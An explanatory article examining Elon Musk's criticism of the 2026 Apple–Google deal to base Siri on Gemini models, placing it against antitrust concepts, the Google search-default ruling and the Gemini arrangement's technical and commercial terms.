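# Elon Musk's criticism of the Apple–Google Gemini deal as a concentration of power

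## What Musk said and what Apple and Google had announced

On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, would be based on Google's artificial intelligence. The same day Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and controls the social network X, objected on X that the arrangement concentrated too much power in Google. Google had already been paying Apple for years to be the default search engine in Safari, Apple's web browser, and that agreement had been central to a long antitrust case.

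Apple and Google announced their "multi-year collaboration" (the Gemini deal) in a four-sentence joint statement, which Google (2026) published on its blog and posted on X. The next generation of Apple Foundation Models, Apple's own AI models, "will be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Those models would help run future features of Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for the AI functions on its devices, including "a more personalized Siri coming this year". According to the statement, Apple had chosen Google "after careful evaluation" as the supplier of "the most capable foundation" for its models. On privacy, the statement said that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for requests too demanding for the device.

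The companies left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the deal's effect on competition. They gave no price or end date, and they did not say whether Apple may use another supplier's models for the same purpose or how either side could leave. They also did not mention ChatGPT, the chatbot from Google's rival OpenAI, which Siri could already consult. Apple separately told reporters that it was making no major changes to the ChatGPT arrangement at the time, according to the Reuters reporting in RTÉ's *Apple, Google strike Gemini deal for revamped Siri*.

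Musk replied to Google's post on X "a couple of hours" after it went up, according to 9to5Mac's *Unsurprisingly, Elon Musk reacts poorly to Apple's new Google Gemini deal* (2026). His full post said the deal "seems like an unreasonable concentration of power for Google", because the company already has Android and Chrome. Musk mistyped "they" as "the"; *Elon Musk Slams Google, Apple Deal* (Kollmann, 2026) kept the typo, while most outlets corrected it. Heise's *AI models*, a German report translated into English with machine assistance, has "inappropriate" instead of "unreasonable".

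Musk had a commercial interest in the matter because his company xAI makes Grok, a competitor of Gemini. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 (Hall, *SpaceXAI completes its Cursor acquisition following Grok Bot and Grok 4.6 release*, 2026). Google had already lost the search case, one of two in which federal judges found it to be an illegal monopolist (Hendrix, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, 2026).

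### Models, assistants and devices

Android is Google's operating system for phones, the basic software that apps run on. Samsung and most other phone makers use it. Apple has its own, iOS, and the two systems together run nearly all the world's smartphones. Chrome is Google's web browser, which people use on computers and phones of every make, including Apple's.

Google uses the name Gemini for both a family of foundation models and an app through which people talk to those models. Foundation models are large AI models trained on broad data, on which their developer or others build products. Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) that the app had more than 750 million monthly users, and that business customers who connect their own software directly to Google's models were processing more than 10 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute.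 The Gemini deal concerns the models and does not put the Gemini app on iPhones.

When someone asks a phone a question, the request passes through three layers. The first is the device and its operating system, and whoever controls it decides which assistant responds to the side button or wake word. The assistant then selects a model to handle the request and presents the result under its own name. The model produces the answer, or a plan of action if the user asked for a task to be done. Control of these layers can rest with one firm or be split among three.

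| What the person uses | Model | Assistant | Device and operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app on a Google Pixel phone | Google | Google | Google |
| Galaxy AI features on a Samsung phone | Largely Google | Samsung | Samsung, running Google's Android |
| ChatGPT through Siri | OpenAI | Apple, passing the question on | Apple |
| Siri under the Gemini deal | Apple, building on Gemini | Apple | Apple |
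| Grok app on an iPhone | xAI | xAI | Apple |

Users have to opt in to ChatGPT, and Siri asks permission before sending a question to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). Gemini, however, underlies the models that Siri uses by default, and this difference matters for Musk's complaint. Parth Talsania, an analyst at Equisights Research quoted by RTÉ, thought the deal pushed OpenAI into "a more supporting role", with ChatGPT no longer in line to be "the default intelligence layer".

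So Google gained a place in one layer of the iPhone, while Apple kept the other two. Musk objected because Google also has Android and Chrome, which belong to other layers, but he did not explain how they made it worse for Google to supply Apple with a model. The most obvious possible connection is reach. Google was already building Gemini into Android, and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told investors later that month that Apple had more than 2.5 billion active devices, according to the transcript Snell published as *This is Tim* (2026). With the deal, Google's models would support the built-in AI features of both major phone systems. Whether that amounts to power, and of what kind, depends on how the word is defined.

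### Three senses of "concentration of power"

An economist might take the phrase to describe a concentrated market, one in which a few firms make most of the sales. The usual measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A market of four firms with 25 percent each scores 2,500, and a market of one firm with 70 percent and three with 10 percent each scores 5,200. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies classified markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

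Market concentration is easy to calculate once the market is defined, but the deal involves both assistants and the models behind them. If the market is consumer assistants, the deal moves no share to Google, because Siri is still Apple's product. If the market is the supply of models to phone makers, Google, which already supplied much of the technology in Samsung's features, has added one of the largest customers in the world. The joint statement includes no prices or volumes, so the size of that change can't be calculated from it.

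A lawyer would more likely think of monopoly power, which in US law is the power to control prices or exclude competition in a defined market. Plaintiffs can sometimes prove it directly, by showing that a firm raised prices well above the competitive level without losing customers. More often they point to a large share of a market that newcomers find hard to enter. How large the share must be is a matter of judgment. In the 1945 case against the aluminum producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand considered 90 percent enough, doubted that 60 or 64 percent was, and said 33 percent was not. Lawyers still use his numbers as a rough guide.

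Neither a large market share nor monopoly power is illegal by itself under US law. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 antitrust statute, forbids monopolizing. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court held that this offense requires a firm to have monopoly power in a relevant market and to have acquired or kept that power willfully, rather than through a better product, business skill or historical accident. Lawyers call the second element exclusionary conduct. A company whose customers all prefer its product can lawfully hold 90 percent of a market and charge high prices. But it can violate Section 2 if it pays retailers to keep rival goods off their shelves and the rivals lose a substantial part of their access to buyers.

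Judges generally assess the conduct using the steps a federal appeals court set out in *United States v. Microsoft* (2001). The plaintiff has to show that the conduct harmed competition itself, not just a competitor's sales. The defendant may then offer a legitimate justification, such as a better or cheaper product. If it does, the plaintiff must rebut the justification or show that the harm outweighs it. Section 2 also covers attempts to monopolize, which require proof of exclusionary conduct, an intent to monopolize and a dangerous probability of success. An attempt claim matters for AI assistants because the business is young and full monopoly power may be hard to prove.

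Musk's sentence falls far short of a legal claim under this test. A plaintiff would have to name the market that Google monopolizes or threatens to monopolize, then show that the Gemini deal shuts rivals out of it. Showing that Grok lost a possible customer would not be enough. The plaintiff would also have to address the reason Apple and Google gave in their joint statement, that Apple chose Gemini because it was the most capable technology on offer. If so, that looks like growth through a better product, which is lawful under *Grinnell*. A court would want evidence for that explanation, and the companies have published none of the evaluation behind it.

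Antitrust law also uses the word "unreasonable", but for restraints of trade rather than concentrations of power. Since 1911 the Supreme Court has read Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements between firms, as a ban on those that restrain trade unreasonably. There is no sign that Musk was alluding to this test.

Many people who worry about technology companies use "concentration of power" more broadly than economists or lawyers do, to mean wide control over what people see and do. A search page shows several links for the reader to choose from, while an assistant may give only one answer. An assistant that can also act for its user, which the industry calls an agent, may choose the restaurant and book the table. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, warned that a monopoly or oligopoly in such agents could put "extraordinary power in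 the hands of a small number of private corporations", with risks to democracy as well as the economy. Tony Fadell, often called the father of the iPod, has also argued that people's choice of assistant matters a great deal (Lovejoy, 2026, *Our choice of AI assistant really matters, says Tony Fadell*).

A company can have this kind of control without breaking competition law. The control belongs mainly to whoever runs the assistant, which on an iPhone is Apple. Google would gain it through the Gemini deal only if supplying the underlying model gave it real influence over what Siri tells people or does for them.

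Musk did not say which of these senses he meant, and he offered no argument beyond the clause about Android and Chrome. The clause fits the broad sense best because it combines products from different markets, which neither a market share nor a Section 2 claim would normally do, but this is an inference from a dozen words. Oddly, he also left out search, the business in which a court had found Google to be a monopolist and in which Apple was its most important partner.

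Others soon guessed at Musk's reasoning. Kollmann suggested he was arguing that Gemini's arrival on the iPhone would create a dominance "that no competitor can overcome". PPC Land thought he was worried about Google's influence across several layers of technology. 9to5Mac reported that some readers saw a hint that xAI might build a phone, while others saw a warning before a lawsuit. Some of these guesses are sensible, but Musk stated none of them in the post. He did not say whether he or his companies would take legal action, as heise noted.

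### What the three parties said afterwards

Neither Apple nor Google appears to have responded to Musk publicly. MacRumors' *Elon Musk Reacts to Apple and Google Teaming on Gemini-Powered Siri* (2026), published the same day, predicted that neither would and said it would be updated if either did. As of late March, the article had no such update.

Both companies discussed the deal with investors but gave few details. On 29 January Cook repeated that Google's technology offered the most capable foundation, but said of the terms that "we're not releasing the details of that", according to MacRumors' *Apple Explains How Gemini-Powered Siri Will Work* (2026). Fortune (2026) described the Apple executives' replies on AI as "canned nonanswers". Six days later Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, added that Google was now Apple's "preferred Cloud provider", and his chief business officer said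 almost the same thing on the same Alphabet call. Alphabet did not answer an investor's question about how the partnership might affect Google's core business, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Alphabet Remains Cautious On Apple Deal, Dodges Investor Question*.

Apple said somewhat more in June, when it unveiled the rebuilt assistant as Siri AI. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, told reporters that "we use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). He was defending Apple's privacy safeguards and did not address whether Google had become too powerful.

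Musk does not seem to have returned to the deal either, although he has discussed the prospects of Google and its rivals. In March he predicted that Google would win the AI race in the West. NDTV's *Elon Musk Picks His Winners In The Global AI Race* collected the mixed reactions to his forecast. By July he had changed his mind about who was ahead, calling Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, "obviously currently the leader in AI", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). Although he has not made this argument himself, that view is consistent with his January post, because a company can dominate how AI reaches people without having the best model.

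## How paying to be the default search engine protected Google's monopoly

The search case is the fullest examination so far of how Google distributes its products. After a trial in late 2023, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in the American markets for general search and for the text ads that run alongside search results. Much of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's 286-page *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) concerns the search default deal, Google's agreement with Apple over Safari.

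Mehta considered Google the best search engine in the industry and credited its engineers for that. He did not think it owed its position to such contracts alone. But he objected to how Google defended its lead, by paying Apple, phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers to preset only Google.

### From one default to the next

The process the court described begins with habit, because most people leave the default search engine in place, and the browser sends it whatever they type into the address bar. Bing is the default in Microsoft's Edge browser and handles about 80 percent of searches there, compared with roughly 6 percent nationwide. The court did not believe that loyalty to Microsoft could explain so large a gap, though some Edge users surely like the company's products. In 2020, Google's own planners projected that if Google lost the Safari default on Apple devices, it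 would lose between 60 and 80 percent of its searches on iPhones.

A search engine can learn from the record each search leaves. If most people who type a phrase skip the first two links and click the third, the third probably belongs higher up. These records also help the search engine decide which web pages to collect, how often to revisit them and what someone meant by a misspelled word. They are most useful for unusual queries, where a small search engine may have no earlier clicks to go by. The court cited an analysis of 3.7 million distinct phrases, which found that 93 percent had appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing. Google collects as much of this data in 13 months as Microsoft does in more than 17 years.

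Better results keep users, and a larger audience attracts advertisers. With more advertisers bidding for the same space, and better data for matching ads to searches, Google earns more from a search than a smaller rival would. When a default comes up for renewal, how much a company can bid for Safari depends on how much it expects to earn there. According to slides that the Department of Justice (2024) used in its closing argument, Google gives Apple 36 percent of its net advertising revenue under their default-search deal. To use invented figures, if Google earned $10 from every hundred Safari searches, Apple would get $3.60. A rival that could earn only $3 from the same searches could give Apple all of it and still offer less than Google.

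Google paid its distributors $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine, and it paid Apple alone an estimated $20 billion in 2022. The agreements covered about 50 percent of general search queries in the United States, and Apple accounted for more than half of those. Google's share of general search rose from 80 percent in 2009 to 89 percent in 2020, and its share on mobile devices was nearly 95 percent.

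In Mehta's view, the contracts were unlawful because they were exclusive. The court found that they shut rivals out of about half the market, known legally as foreclosure, and deprived them of the queries they needed to improve. With so little competition, companies had less reason to invest in search. Google could also raise the price of text ads without considering competitors' prices, which hurt advertisers.

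### How the deal with Apple became exclusive

In the early 2000s, Apple had a license to use Google's search in Safari, with no promise of exclusivity. In 2005, Google agreed to share its advertising revenue with Apple, and Apple agreed in return to make Google the exclusive default.

Apple asked Google for more flexibility in 2009 and again in 2012, and Google refused both times. Apple could have left the deal, but the payment depended on Google being the default throughout Safari, so even a modest trial of another search engine would have put the whole payment at risk.

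According to Department of Justice slides, the 2016 terms made Google the default for all queries in all versions of Safari, and neither company could end the agreement at will. The 2016 amendment also required Apple to keep handling searches much as it had before. Google had worried that suggestions from Siri and Safari, which can take a person straight to a website, would draw searches away from its results pages. The companies later extended the agreement to 2026, with options to renew through 2031.

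Safari's settings let users pick another search engine, such as Bing or DuckDuckGo, a smaller company that markets itself on privacy. DuckDuckGo met with Apple repeatedly in 2018 and 2019 about becoming the default in Safari's private browsing mode, but Apple decided against it. The reason is still disputed. John Giannandrea, then Apple's head of AI, testified that he had opposed the idea because DuckDuckGo took its results from Bing and he doubted its privacy claims. DuckDuckGo (2026) told the appeals court that Google's exclusive contracts had hindered its efforts to distribute its search engine.

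### Neeva's failure

Neeva was the court's best example of a company that could not break into the search market. Sridhar Ramaswamy, who had run Google's advertising business, co-founded it in 2019 to offer ad-free search paid for by subscribers. It first used Bing's results, then built its own index of the web. It had experienced founders, investors' money and a working product, but it could not persuade the major browser and phone companies to make it a default. It closed its search engine in 2023. Ramaswamy testified that Google's payments "basically freeze the ecosystem in place", a passage the Department of Justice quoted on one of its slides.

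Neeva was an imperfect test, since it asked people to pay for something that Google gave away, and the price may have been why it failed. But when its founders closed the search engine, they wrote that persuading people to pay had been easier than getting them to try a new search engine at all. If they were right, Neeva lacked what a default provides, which is a first try by people who would never have gone looking for it.

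### Why Apple did not build its own search engine

The court made a separate finding about Apple. Unlike Bing and Neeva, Apple already had a way to reach iPhone users. It also had money, engineers and some of the technology, because it was already crawling the web to answer Siri questions, and it had hired Giannandrea, Google's head of search. Few companies were in a better position to challenge Google, which was paying Apple billions of dollars a year.

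Apple estimated that running a general search engine would cost $6 billion a year on top of what it already spent on search technology. In 2018, it projected that leaving Google would lose it more than $12 billion in revenue over the first five years, even if it kept 80 percent of the searches. Collecting Google's payments, by contrast, cost Apple almost nothing. The court found that the prospect of losing those payments discouraged Apple from entering the market.

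Apple has given other reasons for not building a search engine. Eddy Cue, its head of services, told the court in December 2024 that one would take many years and many billions of dollars to build, that AI was making the investment riskier, and that Apple did not want the large advertising business it would need. These reasons are plausible, so it is hard to say that Apple would have entered the market if Google had paid it nothing. But the payments still mattered, because an Apple search engine would have had to make up for about $20 billion a year in lost payments before it left Apple better off.

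### How much of Google's share comes from defaults

Google's share of search would be high even if nobody paid for defaults, because many people prefer Google. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used a field experiment to separate that preference from the effect of defaults. In March and April 2024 they recruited American adults who used Chrome or Edge on a desktop or laptop, and who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for up to two months. The final analysis covers 1,461 people, most of whom began as Google users. The economists randomly assigned those Google users to several groups.

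| Group | What the economists did | What the Google users did |
|---|---|---|
| Control (52 people) | Showed them how to change their bookmarks | Kept their search habits |
| Active choice (149) | Asked them to choose a default and showed them how to set it | 1.2 percent chose Bing |
| Default change (136) | Offered $10 to switch to Bing for two days, then left them alone | 81 percent accepted, and 46 percent of those who switched were still using Bing after two months |
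| Switch bonus, $10 (895) | Offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again | 58 percent switched, and 33 percent of those kept Bing |

Two smaller groups of Google users received offers of $1 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks. The $1 offer brought Bing's share to 31 percent, so many people must be close to indifferent between the two search engines. The $25 offer raised it only to 74 percent, so about a quarter would not give up Google even for $25.

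Allcott and colleagues used the results to estimate a model of why people stay with a default. In slightly simplified notation, the share of users who choose the search engine that is not their default is:

share = (1 − φ) × S(Δq − σ(1 − δ))

Here φ is the fraction of users who never think about the setting, and Δq is how much better users believe the alternative is than the default (negative if they think it is worse). The one-time trouble of switching is σ, and δ is the weight people give to the next two-week period relative to the current one, so σ(1 − δ) spreads that trouble over time. The function S gives the fraction of attentive users who would switch. Bing's share on Chrome, where Google is the default, can therefore be low because people never think about the setting, find it a nuisance to change, or underestimate Bing, or because Google really is better.

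The economists estimated that the cost of switching was close to zero, but that 34 percent of users were permanently inattentive and people who had never used Bing tended to underrate it. They concluded that Google's default status on Chrome works mainly by keeping people from trying Bing and learning what it is like.

Google can find support in several of these results. Hardly anyone in the active choice group left Google, even though switching only required following on-screen instructions. In the model, removing all inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs would raise Bing's share from 11 to 24 percent, leaving Google with about three quarters of the desktop market. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points, but consumers would be worse off by an average of $73 a year, because many would be stuck with a search engine they liked less.

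The estimates also cast doubt on the court's account of the role of data. Using Bing's internal logs, the economists estimated that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing's results that people click from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. They also reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants in the $10 group and found no clear effect on how many kept using Bing, although the results were consistent with a drop of up to 9 percentage points. If more data improves results only a little, and users respond only a little to better results, then the loop in which queries provide data and data attracts more queries is weaker than the court believed. Allcott and colleagues call their analysis of the role of data more speculative than the rest.

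For the Justice Department, the most useful result comes from the default change group. These people had agreed to use Bing for two days, and nearly half of those who switched were still using it two months later. Asked why, 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort, and 38 percent said they preferred Bing. So a default keeps people who would rather use another search engine, and it also wins over some who would never have tried the product. The simulated rise from 11 to 24 percent would leave Google dominant, but its main rival would be more than twice its present size.

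These findings may understate the Apple deal's effect. The experiment excluded phones, where the authors say switching could be harder, and it tested Bing as it was in 2024, after 15 years in which Google held most of the important defaults. A two-month study could not show how Bing or Neeva might have developed with those defaults. The participants were also better educated and better paid than American adults overall.

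The economists had ties to both companies. Gentzkow has consulted for Google in litigation, three of his co-authors have worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied the Bing logs. Allcott and Gentzkow have since filed their own brief in the appeal, and a third co-author, Tobias Salz, joined a different brief with another group of economists, according to the list of participants in the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026).

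### Google's defense

Google's main argument on appeal is that it had the better product. According to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, Google told the appeals court in May 2026 that it had won "fair and square", and that Apple and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, "sensibly chose" Google because it gave their users the best experience and earned them the most advertising revenue. The judge recognized the quality of Google's product but still found the company liable, which Google calls "as basic an error of antitrust law as a court can make", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Officially Appeals Search Monopoly Ruling*.

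Mehta answered that a company can have the best product and still break the law by tying up the channels a rival could use to catch up. He also had evidence that competition no longer forced Google to maintain quality. Google concluded in a 2020 study that it would not lose much revenue if it made its search results significantly worse, whereas a company in a competitive market would expect to lose customers.

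Google also argued that the contracts were not exclusive, since anyone can change the default in a few steps. Firefox offers some support for this. Mozilla made Yahoo the default for American users in 2014 and returned to Google in 2017, after finding that users were unhappy with the change. But Firefox users have usually chosen to install a browser themselves, so they may be more willing than the average iPhone owner to look through the settings. The court found that, in practice, the contracts gave Google the most efficient route to users and left rivals with inferior ones, such as persuading people to download an app. Google had also argued that the deals improved browsers and made phones cheaper, but the court saw no proof that exclusivity was necessary for either.

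Google says it did nothing to stop rivals from bidding or Apple from accepting their offers, according to AppleInsider's *Google's $20B Safari search deal with Apple was fair and square*. Microsoft did make offers. Cue testified that Microsoft had been willing to give Apple Bing for free, and that no price would have persuaded Apple to take it. This is strong evidence for Google's view that Apple chose on quality, but it also raises the question of why Google paid so much if Apple would never have switched to Bing. One possible answer is that Apple had other options. It could have given users a choice, sent some searches to other companies or built its own search engine, and all of these would have cost Google money.

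The court doubted that there was much competition for the defaults. Apple and the other distributors had concluded that they could not afford to leave Google, because no rival could replace the revenue. The Department of Justice argues in its appeal brief that Google's control of the defaults denied rivals the means to compete effectively. It adds that the finding of liability should stand even if the appeals court accepts Google's arguments about the browser agreements. The case also covered contracts with Android phone makers and carriers, so Google could conceivably win its argument about Safari and still lose the appeal.

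Much of this stems from a disagreement about how much the government has to prove. Google wanted it to show what the market would have looked like without the contracts. Berkeley Policy Institute's *Amicus Brief to D.C. Circuit Court in United States v. Google* summarizes the argument that a group of economists and legal scholars made to the appeals court in support of that approach. They argued that counterfactual analysis is vital because market structure alone cannot reliably predict how a market will turn out. Mehta instead followed the 2001 *Microsoft* decision, under which it was enough that the conduct could reasonably have contributed significantly to preserving the monopoly. The judges in *Microsoft* reasoned that no one can confidently reconstruct how a technology would have developed without the exclusion, and that the company responsible should bear the consequences of that uncertainty.

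How much the experiment matters could depend on the legal test. If the government must show that Google would have lost its monopoly without the defaults, the experiment is a serious problem for its case, because Google still has three quarters of desktop searches in the simulated market. But under Mehta's test, a barrier that keeps the main rival at less than half its potential size could easily count as contributing significantly to the monopoly.

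## What the Gemini deal gives Google and what stays with Apple

Google pays Apple to make its search engine the default on iPhones, whereas under the Gemini deal Apple pays Google, reportedly about $1 billion a year, to help build a product that carries Apple's name. How similar the two deals are depends on technical details that the companies left out of their January statement. They released most of those details in June, when Apple presented its new software at its annual developers' conference.

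### What "based on Gemini" means

Apple now has five models, which it calls the third generation of Apple Foundation Models and describes as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". They differ in where they run and in size, which is measured in parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

| Model | Where it runs | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core (3 billion parameters) | On the device | General text and image understanding |
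| AFM 3 Core Advanced (20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active at a time) | On Apple's most capable devices | Expressive voices, dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | The standard server model |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Apple's servers | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's data centers | Complex reasoning and tasks that require using other software |

Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, told reporters that Apple had trained the first four models on proprietary data and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). This technique is usually called distillation. Developers collect a strong model's answers to many prompts and train a smaller model to answer similarly. The smaller model gains some of the stronger one's ability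 and costs much less to run. Once trained, it can work without the stronger model.

Apple has not said whose model the training started from, only that all five models "shared a common initial foundation". MacRumors concluded that Google's contribution was distillation and that Apple had not adopted Gemini wholesale, which fits Subramanya's description better. 9to5Mac thought Apple had probably started from Gemini's own foundation models, rebuilt them for its chips and retrained them. The January wording, "based on Google's Gemini models", fits that account better. Subramanya said less about Cloud Pro, only that its quality was similar to that of Google's best models, so it may draw more on Gemini than the others do. Apple also trained the models on Google's AI chips, called TPUs.

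The new models are better than the old ones. In side-by-side tests, Apple's human graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud's answers on 64.7 percent of text prompts and its 2025 predecessor's on 8.7 percent. Nobody outside the two companies can tell how much of that gain came from Gemini, because Apple also changed the models' design and expanded their training. Cloud Pro, the only one of the five that needs Google's data centers, scored roughly 10 percent higher than AFM 3 Cloud on overall satisfaction with its text answers.

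### Where a request goes and who can read it

In January, press reports disagreed about whose computers would run the models. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, a roundup of those reports, described a 1.2-trillion-parameter Gemini model adapted to run on Apple's servers, and a more capable successor that might run on Google's servers. The joint statement mentioned only Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute.

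Apple resolved the matter in June when it announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the system would run outside Apple's data centers for the first time, on Google Cloud. The January statement was therefore accurate, but Private Cloud Compute no longer means a set of machines that Apple owns. It now means a set of software and security rules that Apple also applies to machines in Google's data centers. Apple still runs its own servers as well, and InfoQ (2026) called the change "an expansion, not a migration".

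Suppose someone asks Siri whether their mother's flight is on time. A program on the phone, which Apple calls the System Orchestrator, works out what the request needs. It can search an index of the user's messages and mail for the flight number, check what is on the screen, and use functions inside other apps. A model on the phone answers simple requests, and the orchestrator sends harder ones to one of the server models. For current information, Siri uses what Apple calls its World Knowledge Service, which Federighi said the company had built over many years. 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI* quotes him as saying "We of course don't use Google Search" as the foundation of the system.

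Apple says that neither it nor anyone else can read what people send to Private Cloud Compute, and that the servers keep none of it after responding. On Google's machines, this depends on confidential computing, in which the chips keep data encrypted and isolated even while processing it, so that the data center's owner can't read it. Apple devices send requests only to servers running software that Apple has approved. Apple also keeps a permanent record of the Google hardware it uses and publishes the software for outside researchers to inspect. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google's account of the arrangement, agrees with Apple's on the main points.

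These are strong commitments, and outsiders can check at least some of them. In June, though, Apple said the Google Cloud version would get the full set of protections only gradually, over the summer. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reported that Apple has also begun asking users' permission before its AI features send data to Google Cloud. Apart from that prompt, Siri users have little reason to notice Google. Search Engine Journal found one mention of Google in Apple's two main press releases on the new AI features, and none in the one devoted to Siri.

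### The reported terms and the other candidates

Bloomberg reported a price of about $1 billion a year, and the Financial Times reported that the companies had structured the deal as a cloud-computing contract rather than a license. According to The Information, Apple can adapt the models itself and controls what users see. Press reports describe the deal as non-exclusive. Apple has not confirmed any of these terms, only the "multi-year" duration given in the joint statement, and the amount of computing capacity it has committed to buy is also secret.

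Bloomberg first reported talks between Apple and Google in March 2024, and Pichai testified in the search case in 2025 that he hoped for an agreement by the middle of that year. Apple also considered Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported in November 2025 that Apple had compared Anthropic's and Google's models and thought Anthropic's was better, but that Google made more sense financially, partly because of its existing search relationship with Apple. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had decided not to become Apple's custom supplier.

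Gurman's account seems to conflict with Apple's claim in the joint statement that it chose Google on capability. Both could be true, because Google released Gemini 3 later that November. According to TidBITS (2026), people had long considered OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the best, but Gemini 3's warm reception made Apple's choice unsurprising. But if Gurman was right about the search relationship, Apple's search and Gemini agreements with Google were never entirely separate.

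How easily Apple could leave the deal is uncertain. Users interact with Siri, not Gemini, so Apple could change the model without making them learn a new product. It could refine its next generation of models with another company's outputs, and Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia chips, which other cloud companies also rent out. But the security system uses Google's Titan chip and software that the two companies engineered together, and a new host would have to match both. The contract may also limit what Apple can do with models derived from Gemini once the deal ends. Switching would probably take Apple a year or two.

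### What had shipped by December 2026

Apple released iOS 27, the new iPhone software, on September 14 with the rebuilt assistant, Siri AI. The assistant came out as a beta (test) version, at first only in English, and Apple added more languages on October 26. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) said that in its early tests the assistant could answer complex questions, which the old Siri often could not.

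Siri AI reaches far fewer people than Apple's 2.5 billion active devices would suggest. On phones, it needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later, according to Apple's *WWDC26* (2026). At launch, it was unavailable in China and on iPhones and iPads in the European Union. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act for the delay and said regulators had rejected its proposals for supporting rival assistants safely.

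People can still use ChatGPT within Siri. The new Siri app opens with Apple's assistant, but users of the June test version could quickly switch to ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). Access for other assistants is less certain. In March, Bloomberg's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026) reported that Apple would let competing services into Siri with iOS 27. Early in June, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) described the feature, called Extensions, as open to any AI company that added support for it. Apple then did not announce Extensions at WWDC (Pritchard, 2026, *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*).

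On the day iOS 27 came out, a programmer known as "pdfu" found code in it that would let Anthropic's Claude appear in Siri in the same way as ChatGPT, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026). The code was in parts of the system that Apple does not offer to outside developers. Apple had therefore prepared for more assistants, but the code alone does not give users that choice. Anyone can download the Gemini, Claude or Grok app, but these apps do not get Siri's place on the side button or its access to everything on the phone.

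### What Google gains, compared with search

Being the default search engine brought Google user data and advertising revenue, and Google used the revenue to pay for the next default agreement. If the Gemini deal worked the same way, it should bring Google some form of user data and revenue, and that revenue should help pay for the next agreement.

Google does get a kind of placement. Nobody has to install Siri or change a habit to use it, which Search Engine Journal called "the same advantage that made Google's Safari placement worth billions". But the advantage belongs to Apple's assistant. Allcott and colleagues found that a default can win people over to a product, and an iPhone owner who gets used to Siri AI learns to like Siri. If Apple replaced Gemini next year with an equally good model, that person would probably not notice, and Google would keep no loyal users from the deal.

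The placement could even cost Google search revenue, because Siri AI can answer a question from the web before anyone opens a browser, and Google earns nothing from a search that never reaches its results page. Google guarded against this in its 2016 terms with Apple, yet it has now helped Apple build a much better way of answering questions outside Safari. Helping still made sense for Google, because if Apple was going to build such an assistant with someone's help, Google was better off as the supplier than leaving that role to OpenAI or Anthropic.

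The two deals differ most in the user data Google gets. Google learns from people's searches in Safari, but if Private Cloud Compute works as both companies describe, it receives no record of what they ask Siri. Apple also says it does not train its own models on users' personal data or their interactions with its products, so it has no store of conversations to pass on. As the host, Google can presumably see how much computing Apple uses and when, but that would do little to help it improve Gemini.

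Google does learn from the engineering. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla wrote that the advances made with Apple "will benefit all Google Cloud customers", and Apple is an excellent reference for a company that wants to sell secure AI computing to banks or hospitals. These gains are real, but they are in cloud computing, where Google competes with Amazon and Microsoft and is not the leader.

If the estimates are right, Apple is paying Google about $1 billion a year, a twentieth of the $20 billion that Google paid Apple for search placement in 2022. Alphabet took in more than $400 billion in 2025, so the payment is roughly a quarter of one percent of its revenue and would add little to what Google can already spend on distribution. Google also has to pay for the computers that run Cloud Pro. None of the reports mentions a share of advertising revenue, which is what made search so profitable for both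 companies.

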